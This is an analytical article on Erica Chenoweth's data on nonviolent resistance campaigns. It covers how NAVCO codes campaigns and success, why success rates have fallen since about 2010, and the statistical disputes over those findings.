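# Erica Chenoweth on why nonviolent resistance succeeds less often than it did

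## How Chenoweth counts campaigns and defines success

Nonviolent resistance, also called civil resistance, is struggle by unarmed people who use protests, strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate. In the 2010s people launched more nonviolent campaigns to topple governments or win independence than in any other decade since 1900, but a smaller share of those campaigns succeeded than in the decades before. Much of what scholars know about both trends comes from data that the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and their colleagues have collected since 2006.

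Chenoweth, who uses the pronoun "they," is a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and directs its Nonviolent Action Lab, which Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes. Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* recounts that Chenoweth began a Harvard fellowship in 2006 after studying terrorism, civil war and the major revolutions, and suspected that only violent force had brought about great political change. Chenoweth was challenged to prove this at a workshop arranged by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, an educational foundation. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, the center's academic outreach coordinator, turned the challenge into a research project and spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They called the dataset NAVCO, for Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and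 Outcomes.

Stephan and Chenoweth published their first results in a 2008 journal article, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, where they found that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) set out the argument at length in a book with the same title. They reported that the advantage persisted when they allowed for the type of regime, its strength and its use of repression. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, and Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, dispute how well the statistics support this. The size of the gap surprised Chenoweth, who had assumed that people take up arms only when they expect arms to work.

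### Which campaigns enter the data

NAVCO's main versions count campaigns. In the book's opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan use the word for a sustained run of visible actions aimed at a political goal. It can last for days or years, and unlike a riot, it has discernible leadership and often a name. In *Civil Resistance Beats Violence*, an interview with Spencer (2013), Chenoweth said a campaign needs at least 1,000 visible participants, some coordination and sustained participation, so a single protest of 400,000 people does not qualify if nothing follows.

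The campaign must also be "maximalist," meaning that it aims to remove a national government, expel an occupier or colonial power, or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth therefore left out the civil rights movement in the United States. They chose these extreme goals because other scholars usually associate them with violence and a skeptic would expect unarmed people to fail. A success rate based on these cases doesn't directly show how often campaigns for higher wages or a cleaner river succeed. In their original set of 323 campaigns, the researchers still kept about ten that fit none of the three goals, including the struggle against apartheid in South Africa.

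Sorting the campaigns into nonviolent and violent takes judgment, because few are purely one or the other. Some organizations, such as the African National Congress in South Africa, used both methods over their lifetimes. Chenoweth and Stephan classify each campaign by its primary method and by whether the participants were civilians or armed militants. A campaign can still count as nonviolent if the government uses violence or if the movement uses a little. About 30 of the campaigns they classed as nonviolent included some violence by the movement.

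Chenoweth told Spencer that if violence became a movement's main method partway through, the researchers recorded a failed nonviolent campaign followed by a new violent one. Under that rule, an uprising like Syria's in 2011, which began unarmed and turned into a civil war, adds a failure to the nonviolent record. In the 2008 article, the whole campaign instead counts as violent if it "committed a significant amount of violence," which removes it from the nonviolent record.

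Chenoweth and Stephan also compiled the two halves of the list differently. For nonviolent campaigns, they began with bibliographies and case lists by specialists in civil resistance, checked them against encyclopedias and case studies, and then asked experts to identify anything missing, especially failures. A nonviolent campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included. For violent campaigns, they relied mainly on the Correlates of War project, a standard database of wars, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both thresholds exclude movements that a government crushed at the start. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that this omission could tilt the nonviolent list toward success, since large, mature campaigns attract the most reporting, and they called it the major limitation of their study.

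### What counts as success

A campaign counts as a success in the 2011 book if it achieved its full stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The peak is the year with the most participants or, where there are no usable numbers, the year the campaign ended. The 2008 article allowed two years from the campaign's end.

The second condition excludes campaigns whose goals were met for other reasons. The Nazis left Greece because the Allies were winning the war, so Chenoweth and Stephan do not code the Greek resistance to the occupation as a full success.

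A campaign counts as a "limited success" if it wins significant concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy for a region, a share of local power, or a change of dictator without an election. A campaign that wins less is a failure. In 2008 the researchers also coded campaigns still under way as failures, among them the West Papuan campaign against Indonesian rule, which dates from 1964. Chenoweth's later percentages cover only campaigns that have ended. The older practice lowers the success rate for whichever side has more unfinished campaigns, presumably the armed side, since an insurgency can last for decades.

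Serbia in 2000 is one of the clearest cases in the data. Students founded the resistance group Otpor in October 1998, according to Kurtz's *Otpor and the Struggle for Democracy in Serbia (1998-2000)* (2010). Two years later Slobodan Milošević, the country's ruler, tried to steal an election. Hundreds of thousands of protesters came peacefully into Belgrade on October 5 and controlled the parliament and the state broadcaster by the end of the day, according to the magazine *Reason*. Milošević acknowledged defeat on October 6.

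Most of the coding is straightforward. The opposition wanted to remove the incumbent, which makes the campaign maximalist. It had organizations, leaders and far more than 1,000 participants, and it relied on unarmed methods. Milošević fell within a day of the great demonstration, well inside the one-year window. Only the "discernible effect" test requires some judgment, because Western governments had supported the opposition. *Whither the Bulldozer?*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace, concludes that foreign aid helped to build and sustain the coalition of parties, civic groups, media and unions, but that Serbian organizations and Serbian action contributed most. Chenoweth and Stephan list Milošević's government among the autocratic regimes that nonviolent action removed.

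The police decided the outcome that day, but accounts differ on how. In a talk, Chenoweth (2025, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*) described officers who pretended not to hear the order to fire, while activists listened in on stolen walkie-talkies and realized that they had won. In Reason's version, the police acknowledged their orders and refused to carry them out. Khodunov (2022) attributes the refusal to the chiefs of the army and the police. All three describe what the literature calls defection, in which people whose obedience a ruler needs stop obeying.

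Events after the one-year window do not change how a campaign is classified. Ukrainians drove out President Viktor Yanukovych in February 2014, and Russia then seized Crimea and fueled a war in the country's east. The campaign still counts as a success under the one-year rule. Chenoweth concedes that other scholars contest this definition, but defends it as the most reliable one for comparing many cases. That seems fair for a count of this kind, as long as readers do not take "success" to mean that life improved.

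### Why unarmed campaigns should win

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the advantage of nonviolent campaigns to higher participation. Joining a boycott or a strike is easier than joining a guerrilla band because the physical demands are lower, fewer people have moral objections, information about how to join is easier to find, and the commitment is smaller. Nonviolent campaigns can therefore attract more people from a wider range of backgrounds. A large campaign survives arrests better, can vary its tactics, and can disrupt daily life enough to make the status quo hard to maintain.

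The variety of a movement's participants matters as much as their number because every autocrat depends on "pillars of support," the soldiers, police, officials, business owners and state media whose cooperation keeps the system running. A movement that cuts across class, region and party has a better chance of reaching these people and persuading them to defect. In South Africa, many white business owners came to voice support for the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army sided with the opposition to Ferdinand Marcos, and crowds of civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to shield them from loyal troops.

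In the theory, repression "backfires" when the public sees an attack on protesters as unjust and the ruler loses support as a result. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred nonviolent protesters in Dili, in occupied East Timor. A British cameraman filmed the massacre, broadcasters showed it around the world, and the independence movement stepped up its nonviolent protests and carried them into Indonesia itself. A government can justify shooting at guerrillas far more easily than shooting at nonviolent protesters. Its supporters also have less to fear from a movement that is not trying to kill them, so bargaining and defection are less dangerous.

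In 2008, Stephan and Chenoweth tested campaigns that the regime had met with violence. The nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as the armed ones, and defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make these defections more likely, but found no statistically significant effect. Among winning campaigns, though, defections occurred in about 52 percent of the nonviolent cases and 32 percent of the violent ones. The researchers suggested that their measure was too strict, because it counted only large-scale breakdowns among soldiers and police and so missed officials and civilians who changed sides, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

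That is plausible, but the evidence that nonviolence leads to defection then comes more from cases like Serbia than from the statistics. The statistical support for backfire is also limited. When the researchers analyzed nonviolent campaigns separately, a violent response from the regime made no significant difference to the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns did better under repression than armed campaigns did, but that doesn't show that repression helped them.

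### The versions of the data and the long-run totals

NAVCO now consists of several datasets, and their figures do not always match. Versions numbered 1.x have one entry per campaign. Version 2.1 has one entry for each year of a campaign, so researchers can follow its size or how the state treats it over time. Version 3.0 records individual events. The time spans below come from Chenoweth's list of data projects and *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay 2022).

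| Version | Years covered | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1900–2006 | 323 campaigns, the basis of the 2011 book |
| 1.2 | 1945–2014 | Campaigns |
| 1.3 | 1900–2019 | Campaigns |
| 1.4 | 1900–2021 | Campaigns; no release date as of September 2026 |
| 2.1 | 1945–2013 | 389 campaigns, year by year |
| 3.0 | 1990–2011 | Violent and nonviolent events in 26 countries |

On its page about the project, Harvard's Ash Center writes that the latest version covers 627 mass mobilizations from 1900 to 2021, the same span as NAVCO 1.4. It also writes that the data exclude maximalist campaigns, but it appears to mean "include only." Harvard used that wording in its 2020 announcement, *Interactive map of mass uprisings around the world shows nonviolence works*, and Chenoweth and Shay describe NAVCO as a record of maximalist campaigns.

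*The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) describes 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including reformist movements, which have smaller aims, as well as maximalist ones. Each episode had at least a thousand participants and lasted more than a week.

For the long-run totals, Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, combined NAVCO 1.3 with the maximalist cases in Major Episodes of Contention. The result was 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent resistance and 303 involved organized armed struggle. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank, a minority that used violence alongside the main movement. By the time of the essay 565 of the 628 had ended, with these results:

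| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The two-to-one ratio is nearly the same as in 2008, although the list of campaigns behind it has grown. The 2011 book had over a hundred nonviolent campaigns, and the 2020 essay has 325. New uprisings explain only part of the increase. By Chenoweth's count, 96 nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s and 60 in the decade before, which leaves at least 169 that began before 2007. The researchers had evidently found dozens of older campaigns that the first search missed. The ratio is an average over 120 years, however, and doesn't show a sharp drop after 2010.

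## How far the success rate has fallen, and how firm the figures are

From the 1960s until about 2010, nonviolent campaigns to topple governments or win independence succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, and the rate reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 percent. Chenoweth published these figures in the 2020 essay, and Harvard Magazine still used them in 2025.

The success rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, but that was the best decade in the record. Compared with the weakest decade since the 1960s, the drop may be under ten percentage points.

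Armed campaigns did worse, with only 8 percent succeeding since 2010, continuing a decline that began in the 1970s. Nonviolent campaigns therefore had an advantage of about 4-to-1 in the 2010s, compared with 2-to-1 over the whole period, even though their own success rate fell. But the newer ratio depends on few armed victories. There were two in 25 campaigns, and a third would bring the ratio below 3-to-1.

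According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth at first wondered whether the decline was only a statistical effect of the growing number of campaigns. If protest becomes the usual way to challenge a government, more campaigns with poor prospects will presumably start, and the average success rate will fall even if no particular campaign has become harder to win. Chenoweth rejected this explanation because armed campaigns have become rarer and also lose more often.

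That argument isn't conclusive. Armed campaigns were already succeeding less often in the 1980s and 1990s, while nonviolent ones were succeeding more often, so the two rates can move for separate reasons. The number of new nonviolent campaigns also rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. If 60 of those 96 had succeeded 40 percent of the time and the other 36 had succeeded 24 percent of the time, the combined rate would be 34 percent. This split is invented, but it shows that additional, weaker campaigns could explain part of the fall.

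### When the decline began

Accounts of Chenoweth's research differ on when the success rate fell. Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarized an article in which Chenoweth put the average rate above 50 percent between 1940 and 2010 and found a marked decrease from 2010 to 2016. New Savanna's *Protests have been on the rise since the 1950s* (2019) quotes a press report that said the rate had fallen from 70 percent to 30 percent over twenty years, with the reversal in the mid-2000s. Chenoweth and Shay, using NAVCO 2.1, date the decline from 2001.

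These dates are compatible, since a rate that peaked at 65 percent in the 1990s could fall for several years and still be above 40 percent in 2010. The 2001 date puts the start of the decline well before the Arab uprisings of 2010–11, whose failures are the best known. Chenoweth and Shay extended the data past 2006 partly because some scholars suspected that campaigns had become less successful since those uprisings. But their version stops in 2013, so it covers only the first few years of the period in which the 2020 essay found the lowest rates.

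In April 2025 Chenoweth said that the decline was continuing and had been especially fast over the previous ten years. Chenoweth added that armed movements had become less effective than at any time in the past 125 years.

### Reform movements

In the same talk, Chenoweth described results from work with Sooyeon Kang on movements with smaller aims, such as higher wages, environmental protection or civil rights. Over the past couple of decades, governments and other opponents have defeated a growing share of these movements. The movements have also become less likely to win significant concessions short of their full demands, while the share that win everything they ask for has stayed about the same.

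This differs from maximalist campaigns, which won outright less often. Among reform movements, the decline is in partial successes, where a government makes some concessions. If the finding holds, the decline extends well beyond revolutions and is harder to explain by anything specific to toppling dictators.

Chenoweth and Kang rely on English-language sources to find their cases, and those sources probably gave a failed strike in, say, Bolivia much less coverage in 1975 than in 2015. If so, the early record is missing defeats, and some of the apparent rise in defeats comes from better reporting.

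### Campaigns that had not yet ended

Chenoweth's percentages also leave out unfinished campaigns. Nearly all the nonviolent campaigns of the 1990s had presumably finished by 2020, but many from the 2010s had not.

The 2020 essay gives enough numbers for a rough test. Of the 96 nonviolent campaigns that began between 2010 and 2019, 15 began in 2019 alone, and 24 others were continuing as that year ended. If all 15 of the newest were also still open, then 39 campaigns were unfinished and 57 had ended. A success rate of just under 34 percent among the 57 means 19 victories. The final rate for the decade would then depend on the other 39:

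| Later victories among the 39 open campaigns | Final success rate for all 96 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 13 | 33% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 30 | 51% |
| 39 | 60% |

This illustrates the possible error but is not an estimate, because some of the 24 may have begun before 2010 and some of the 15 may have ended within the year. If about half of the open campaigns eventually won, the 2010s would look much like the weaker decades before them. Even if all of them won, the decade would fall short of the 1990s.

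The rate could also drop further, depending on whether long campaigns do better or worse than short ones. Either is plausible, since a government may crush a weak movement within weeks and a strong movement may win within days. Chenoweth's statement in 2025 that the decline had continued suggests that late victories did not restore the decade's success rate. A recount of the same 96 campaigns would be better evidence, and NAVCO 1.4, which runs to 2021, could provide much of that evidence once the researchers release the dataset.

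Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab writes that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90 percent of cases since 2010, but it gives no source, definition or number of cases. The figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 essay. A success rate of just under 34 percent means that about 66 percent of finished campaigns did not succeed, and some of those won limited concessions. Counting all 39 ongoing campaigns as defeats would raise the share to only 80 percent.

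The Lab may be counting a narrower group, since not every maximalist campaign demands democracy, or it may count a campaign as a success only if democracy follows. It may also be using later data. Until the Lab explains its number, the 2020 figures are safer to cite.

### Failures that nobody recorded

A campaign that topples a government enters the historical record whether or not it was armed. A failed insurgency usually does too, because it leaves many dead, but a failed nonviolent campaign can go unrecorded. Dworschak calls this a streetlight effect, after the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

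The sources behind the 2011 book make the problem likely. One of the main works that Chenoweth and Stephan used for nonviolent campaigns was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, which naturally features movements that won. Another emphasized British examples and left out material in languages other than English. Dworschak also cites the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who in 2015 identified 13 campaigns in South America that the researchers had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that the first version had missed some cases but said Lehoucq might have used different criteria.

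The gaps are probably larger in earlier decades, which matters for the trend over time. In a 2020 essay, Chenoweth lists better information technology as one possible reason why the number of known campaigns has grown, since events that once went unreported are now easier to learn about. If researchers now find failures that they would have missed in 1975 or 1995, the recorded success rate will fall even if movements succeed as often as before.

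The success rate for the 1990s would drop from 65 percent to the 2010s' 34 percent only if about nine failed campaigns had gone unrecorded for every ten in the data. That seems too many. For a decade with a 41 percent success rate, the same drop to 34 percent would take only about two unrecorded failures for every ten campaigns, which is easy to believe. Missing cases could therefore explain much of the gap between the 2010s and the weaker earlier decades, but probably not the gap between the 2010s and the 1990s.

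If the first list had left out mainly failures, the older nonviolent campaigns that the researchers added between 2008 and 2020 should have lowered the success rate for the older period. The rough split used above, with 39 open campaigns and 19 victories in the 2010s, implies that about 55 percent of the nonviolent campaigns that ended before that decade had succeeded, against 53 percent in the 2008 article. This gives no sign that the missing campaigns were mostly defeats, but the comparison is loose because the coding rules changed in between, and the later searches may have missed the same kinds of campaigns as the first.

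The 2020 count merges two datasets whose compilers found cases in different ways, which adds uncertainty to every percentage. Dworschak notes that NAVCO 1.3 was also the first version in its series to mention news articles as a source. But the merger can't easily create a sudden drop in 2010, because both datasets start before the 1960s. The decline that Chenoweth and Shay found also appears in NAVCO alone.

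### The dispute over the 2011 comparison

Dworschak mainly challenged the book's claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Dworschak reran the book's eight main regressions, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while holding other factors constant, and reproduced the coefficients, but the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them. The book had marked those three results as highly significant, but according to a footnote, the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

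Dworschak then tested the most comprehensive model that still showed an effect. It used 134 campaigns, 50 of them nonviolent, and its result was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. To simulate missing cases, Dworschak took 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that had been left out of the model for lack of data, estimated their missing values statistically, and added a few at a time in 10,000 random draws. Adding one campaign made the result insignificant in most draws.

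The result was harder to overturn when Dworschak stopped holding campaign size constant. It then took more than 7 added failures to overturn the effect in one version of the model and more than 17 in another. There is a good case for leaving size out, since Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works largely by attracting more people, and comparing only campaigns of equal size removes that benefit. But a movement may also choose nonviolence because it is already large, in which case leaving size out overstates the effect of nonviolence. A single campaign could overturn the result in the model as published, but that finding probably makes the underlying advantage look weaker than it is.

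In a paper dated April 27, 2026, Crabtree and Holbein reported that the book had misreported some results in ways that favored civil resistance, and that other results did not hold after modest changes to the models. They also objected to the book's use of instrumental variables, which are factors that influence which method a movement chooses and affect the outcome only through that choice. Dworschak had already pointed out that the book's instruments included how democratic the government was and how powerful the state was, both of which could easily affect the outcome directly. Crabtree and Holbein concluded that the data offer no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective, but they stressed that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

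Stephan and Chenoweth posted a two-page erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables that same month, replacing an erratum from 2019. They defended their conclusion in a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, a title evidently meant to answer their critics. Chenoweth dates the paper August 26, 2026, in *Data Projects*.

Most of this dispute has no bearing on the decline. The book's data stop in 2006, and its regressions compare nonviolent campaigns with violent ones rather than comparing decades. Even if Crabtree and Holbein are right on every point, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns still fell from 65 percent to under 34 percent in Chenoweth's later data.

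Two of the criticisms do carry over to the rates by decade: the problem of missing failures, and the possibility that some unmeasured factor explains the result. The rates are raw percentages that aren't adjusted for where campaigns took place or what kinds of governments they faced. The 4-to-1 ratio for the 2010s is also unadjusted, and the critics' doubts about the older ratio apply to it at least as much.

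### A test with other data

Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Only a Moment in Time?*, writing that claims of a decline "rest largely on descriptive patterns and smoothed trends." They tested the trend from 1900 to 2019 with Opposition Movements and Groups, a separate dataset of mass campaigns. They selected campaigns that called for democracy and had at least 1,000 participants, and asked whether autocracies that experienced one were more likely to become democracies during the campaign or in the two years after it. They counted a country as having become a democracy when its score on an expert-rated index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, rose past 0.4.

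Their model controlled for income, population and how long the country had been an autocracy, and it let the effect of mobilization change from year to year. They found no clear effect for most of the 20th century. A positive effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000, and then weakened. By about 2014 it was no longer statistically significant. The pattern held when they left out any one region, including the Middle East and North Africa, so the failures of the Arab uprisings do not explain it. They found a similar curve when they used NAVCO's nonviolent campaigns instead.

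Dahl and colleagues therefore see the early 1980s to the early 2010s as the exception, and the present as a return to normal. That is true of transitions to democracy, but Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if the government falls, whatever replaces it. The recent period does look new on a measure closer to Chenoweth's, whether leaders lost power. Dahl and colleagues found that mass mobilization had made leaders more likely to lose power for most of the 20th century, and that this effect disappeared around 2010.

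They also found that more than 20 successes from the peak years would have to become failures before the peak noticeably flattened, while about 10 failures since 2010 would have to become successes to weaken the recent decline substantially. Ten transitions to democracy is a fair number for a single decade, but the decline is still less secure than the peak. The last two years of the data are also uncertain, since a campaign from 2019 could have led to democracy in 2021 without appearing in the results. But the effect had already faded by 2014, too early for unfinished campaigns to be the main reason.

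## Changes within the movements

In the 2020 essay, Chenoweth attributed most of the decline to four changes in the movements. Campaigns had become smaller, they relied too heavily on demonstrations and on digital organizing, and more of them had a violent flank. Chenoweth found less support for two other explanations, that regimes had become tougher and better at learning and that the United States had stopped defending protesters abroad.

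Chenoweth returned to these causes in the closing chapter of a 2021 book, *Civil Resistance: What Everyone Needs to Know*. Bhargava and Hanbury's review of the book, *Renewing the Lineage of Nonviolent Movement*, lists a fifth cause from that chapter, "smart repression," which weakens a movement without provoking public outrage. When Lau (2021), in *Histories of Violence*, asked whether governments had become smarter, Chenoweth mentioned selective repression first but talked mostly about the movements' own difficulties.

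### Smaller campaigns

In the 1980s, the average nonviolent campaign drew about 2 percent of the country's population at its peak. The average rose to 2.7 percent in the 1990s, began to fall in the 2000s, and has been 1.3 percent since 2010. Exceptions include the protests against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in 2017 and 2019, which drew millions.

Bhargava and Hanbury compare the 1.3 percent with Chenoweth's "3.5% rule," the claim that no revolution has failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part in a peak event. Later work found exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain, and Chenoweth now calls it a rule of thumb. The average campaign of the 1990s also fell short of 3.5 percent, yet 65 percent of that decade's campaigns succeeded, so missing the threshold can't explain much of the decline.

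Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, analyzed nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and had usable participation figures for 80 of them. Larger campaigns were significantly more likely to succeed. For a campaign with an even chance of winning, their coefficients imply that halving the number of participants lowers the chance of success by five or six percentage points. The drop in participation from 2.7 to 1.3 percent is about a halving, so smaller crowds would account for roughly a fifth of the 31-point fall in the success rate since the 1990s. This estimate is rough, since Chenoweth and Schock considered their sample too small to give much confidence in the results.

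The average may also have fallen because more small campaigns started, even if large movements did not shrink. In a hypothetical case where 60 of the 96 campaigns of the 2010s matched the 1980s average of 2 percent and the other 36 drew only 0.2 percent, the average would be 1.3 percent. Gaps in the older record would have a similar effect if the missing campaigns were mostly small.

### Demonstrations and digital organizing

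Most people associate civil resistance with marches, so organizers tend to start with them, often before they have a strategy or the ability to keep going. Chenoweth argues that a general strike or a mass stay-at-home puts more pressure on elites because it disrupts the economy directly. It can also be safer. Chenoweth told Lau that the Sudanese movement responded to massive violence in 2019 by switching from sit-ins and demonstrations to stay-at-homes and a general strike, which kept people involved without exposing them to the security forces.

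In one of the book's examples, Vidkun Quisling, the head of the Nazis' puppet government in Norway, tried to impose Nazi ideas on the schools in 1942. Eighty-three percent of teachers refused, went on strike or taught underground. Quisling sent 500 of them to a concentration camp, but he backed down after parents rallied to the teachers' cause. The teachers didn't need to march, but a refusal on that scale depends on people who already know and trust one another.

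Chenoweth gives no figures for how many campaigns relied mainly on demonstrations in each decade. It is plausible that movements have come to depend on demonstrations more, but without such figures nobody can estimate how much of the decline in success rates this change explains.

The argument about digital organizing draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whose 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas* Chenoweth cites. Before the internet, a movement usually had to build an organization to bring out a large crowd. The people it needed to raise money, settle disputes and make decisions were still there after the march. Social media lets organizers gather a crowd before they have built an organization. The movement may then look as strong as an older one of the same size but have nobody who can plan its next step or negotiate for it.

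Chenoweth adds that many recent movements choose to be leaderless. Chenoweth told Lau that a movement needs some form of collective leadership, though not necessarily a single leader, and a plan for replacing people the government arrests. Otherwise one defeat can end the campaign. Online organizing also makes surveillance easier.

Social media could have worsened the decline in success but could not have started it. Chenoweth and Shay date the decline from 2001, and crowds began to shrink in the same decade, but Facebook did not open to the general public until 2006.

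Crowds also became smaller on average even though gathering them became easier. One explanation is that digital tools help many weak campaigns grow just large enough to be included in the data, which would lower both the average size and the average success rate.

### Violent flanks

From the 1970s until 2010, between 30 and 35 percent of nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank. In the 2010s, more than half did. Chenoweth argues that even limited violence, such as street fighting with police, tends to bring indiscriminate repression on the whole movement, and that this repression is less likely to backfire because the participants are harder to present as innocent victims.

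Chenoweth and Schock provide the numbers needed to estimate the effect. They separated campaigns with an armed wing of their own from those that merely shared a country with an armed group:

| Nonviolent campaigns, 1900–2006 | Number | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| No violent flank | 58 | 60% |
| Armed wing within the movement | 29 | 41% |
| Separate armed group in the country | 19 | 53% |
| Either kind of flank | 48 | 46% |

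Campaigns with a violent flank succeeded 14 percentage points less often than those without one, and their share of all campaigns rose by about 20 points in the 2010s. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 3 points in the overall success rate. For armed wings within the movement, the gap was 19 points, which gives a drop of about 4. Even a gap of 30 points, about twice what Chenoweth and Schock measured, would give a drop of only 6. Violent flanks would then explain about a tenth of the fall since the 1990s, or a fifth if the gap were 30 points. They could explain more of the smaller drop from the weaker decades before 2010, when the success rate was only a little above 40 percent.

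This assumes that flanks do as much damage now as they did before 2006. They may do more, but the damage would have to be far greater to explain the whole decline. If campaigns without a flank had kept winning 65 percent of the time, those with one would have had to lose almost every time to bring the overall success rate below 34 percent.

The figure of 3 points may also be too high. The 14-point gap was not statistically significant, and it remained insignificant in all ten models in which Chenoweth and Schock tested it. They also counted a flank only if it was armed and had killed at least one person on the other side, whereas Chenoweth's 2020 essay includes street fighting and attacks on counterprotesters. Chenoweth reviewed later research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023) and concluded that organized armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success,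 but that unarmed collective violence has "more ambiguous effects." If much of the increase since 2010 consists of rioting and stone-throwing, the 14-point gap overstates how much that increase has hurt movements' chances.

The estimates for size and flanks also overlap. Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with a flank drew about 50,000 participants on average, compared with 100,000 for the others, after adjusting for the country's population. When they held campaign size constant, the estimated effect of a flank shrank from about 15 points to 3. Flanks may therefore harm campaigns mainly by keeping people away. Even if the effects of size and flanks were entirely separate, they would add up to about 9 of the 31 points.

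### Weaknesses that repression may cause

Decade averages show that movements changed as their success rate fell, but not that the changes caused the decline. Repression could have produced all four changes. People who expect the police to shoot stay at home, so crowds shrink. General strikes are much harder to call once a government has broken the trade unions, and activists may avoid having leaders because leaders get arrested. According to Chenoweth's essay, governments also often send infiltrators to provoke violence.

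Failure may also cause some of these changes. Many people join a campaign only once it seems to be winning, so success can produce large crowds as well as result from them. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledged a similar problem with their finding that movements with violent flanks tend to have smaller crowds, since a movement that can't attract people may turn to violence out of frustration.

To rule out dwindling crowds as the cause of the armed struggle, Chenoweth and Schock looked closely at four campaigns in which it had begun before the nonviolent campaign or at the height of participation. In the failed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961, armed groups clearly hurt the nonviolent movement. In the successful campaigns in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, they helped in some ways and hurt in others. Chenoweth and Schock concluded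 that large campaigns often win despite a violent flank but seldom because of one. These cases are useful evidence against the idea that violence helps, but four cases can't show how much of the recent decline violence caused.

Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, tested part of Chenoweth's explanation directly. Holmberg was a graduate student at Uppsala University and published the study in the *Pax et Bellum Journal*. It uses NAVCO 2.1 to compare nonviolent campaigns in 1945–1999 with those in 2000–2013, counting each year of a campaign separately:

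| Average per campaign-year | 1945–1999 | 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the peak event | 581,000 | 155,000 |
| Kinds of social diversity, out of nine | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Repression backfired | 61% | 39% |
| Security forces defected | 25% | 14% |
| Nonviolent discipline | 79% | 86% |

The drop in participation supports Chenoweth's explanation, although a few very large campaigns raise the average for the earlier period. The largest campaign in that period had 10 million participants, while the largest in the later period had 2 million. Movements also became less diverse, which should make it harder to persuade a government's supporters to defect.

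Holmberg's finding on violence was the opposite of what Chenoweth's fourth cause predicts. Chenoweth and Shay, using the same dataset, found that incidental violence by dissidents had become more common. Both findings can be right, because Holmberg counted a campaign as disciplined if it had no violent flank or if it clearly committed itself to nonviolence in response to one. Campaigns may have had more violence around them and disowned it more often. But this information was missing for about a third of the later campaign-years, and the data end in 2013, before most of the decade in which Chenoweth found the sharp increase.

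Holmberg also ran regressions and concluded that falling participation and fewer defections by security forces caused the decline. The evidence for this is weak. The model for the later period has only 84 observations, and it estimates that backfire multiplied the odds of success more than 10,000 times, a figure that Holmberg also distrusted. The share of successful campaign-years rose slightly between the two periods, because later campaigns were shorter. Fewer defections could mean either that movements had become worse at winning soldiers over or that regimes had become better at keeping them loyal.

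NAVCO's yearly entries could help settle the matter. If campaigns usually shrank after a crackdown, repression would be the more likely cause, and if they were already small beforehand, the movements' own weaknesses would matter more. Holmberg's regressions do not test the order of events. The answer would matter to activists because better training and planning can improve a bad strategy much more than they can calm a frightened population.

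### After the pandemic

Chenoweth ended the 2020 essay on a hopeful note, calling the coronavirus pandemic "a much-needed reset." It had emptied the streets, and Chenoweth expected movements to use the pause for work they had neglected, such as building coalitions, training people and planning for the long term. Activists were setting up mutual-aid networks, and workers were striking for safer conditions. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three checkpoints.

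*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul 2026) describes a wave of youth-led protests in 2025, from Indonesia and Nepal to Madagascar and Peru. The uprisings in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024 inspired activists in Asia. Most of the protesters were angry about corruption and economic hardship, organized online, and avoided formal leaders. Chenoweth and Cebul warn that such movements struggle to contain violence or to make credible promises in negotiations, largely the same weaknesses that Chenoweth had hoped the pandemic would help to fix.

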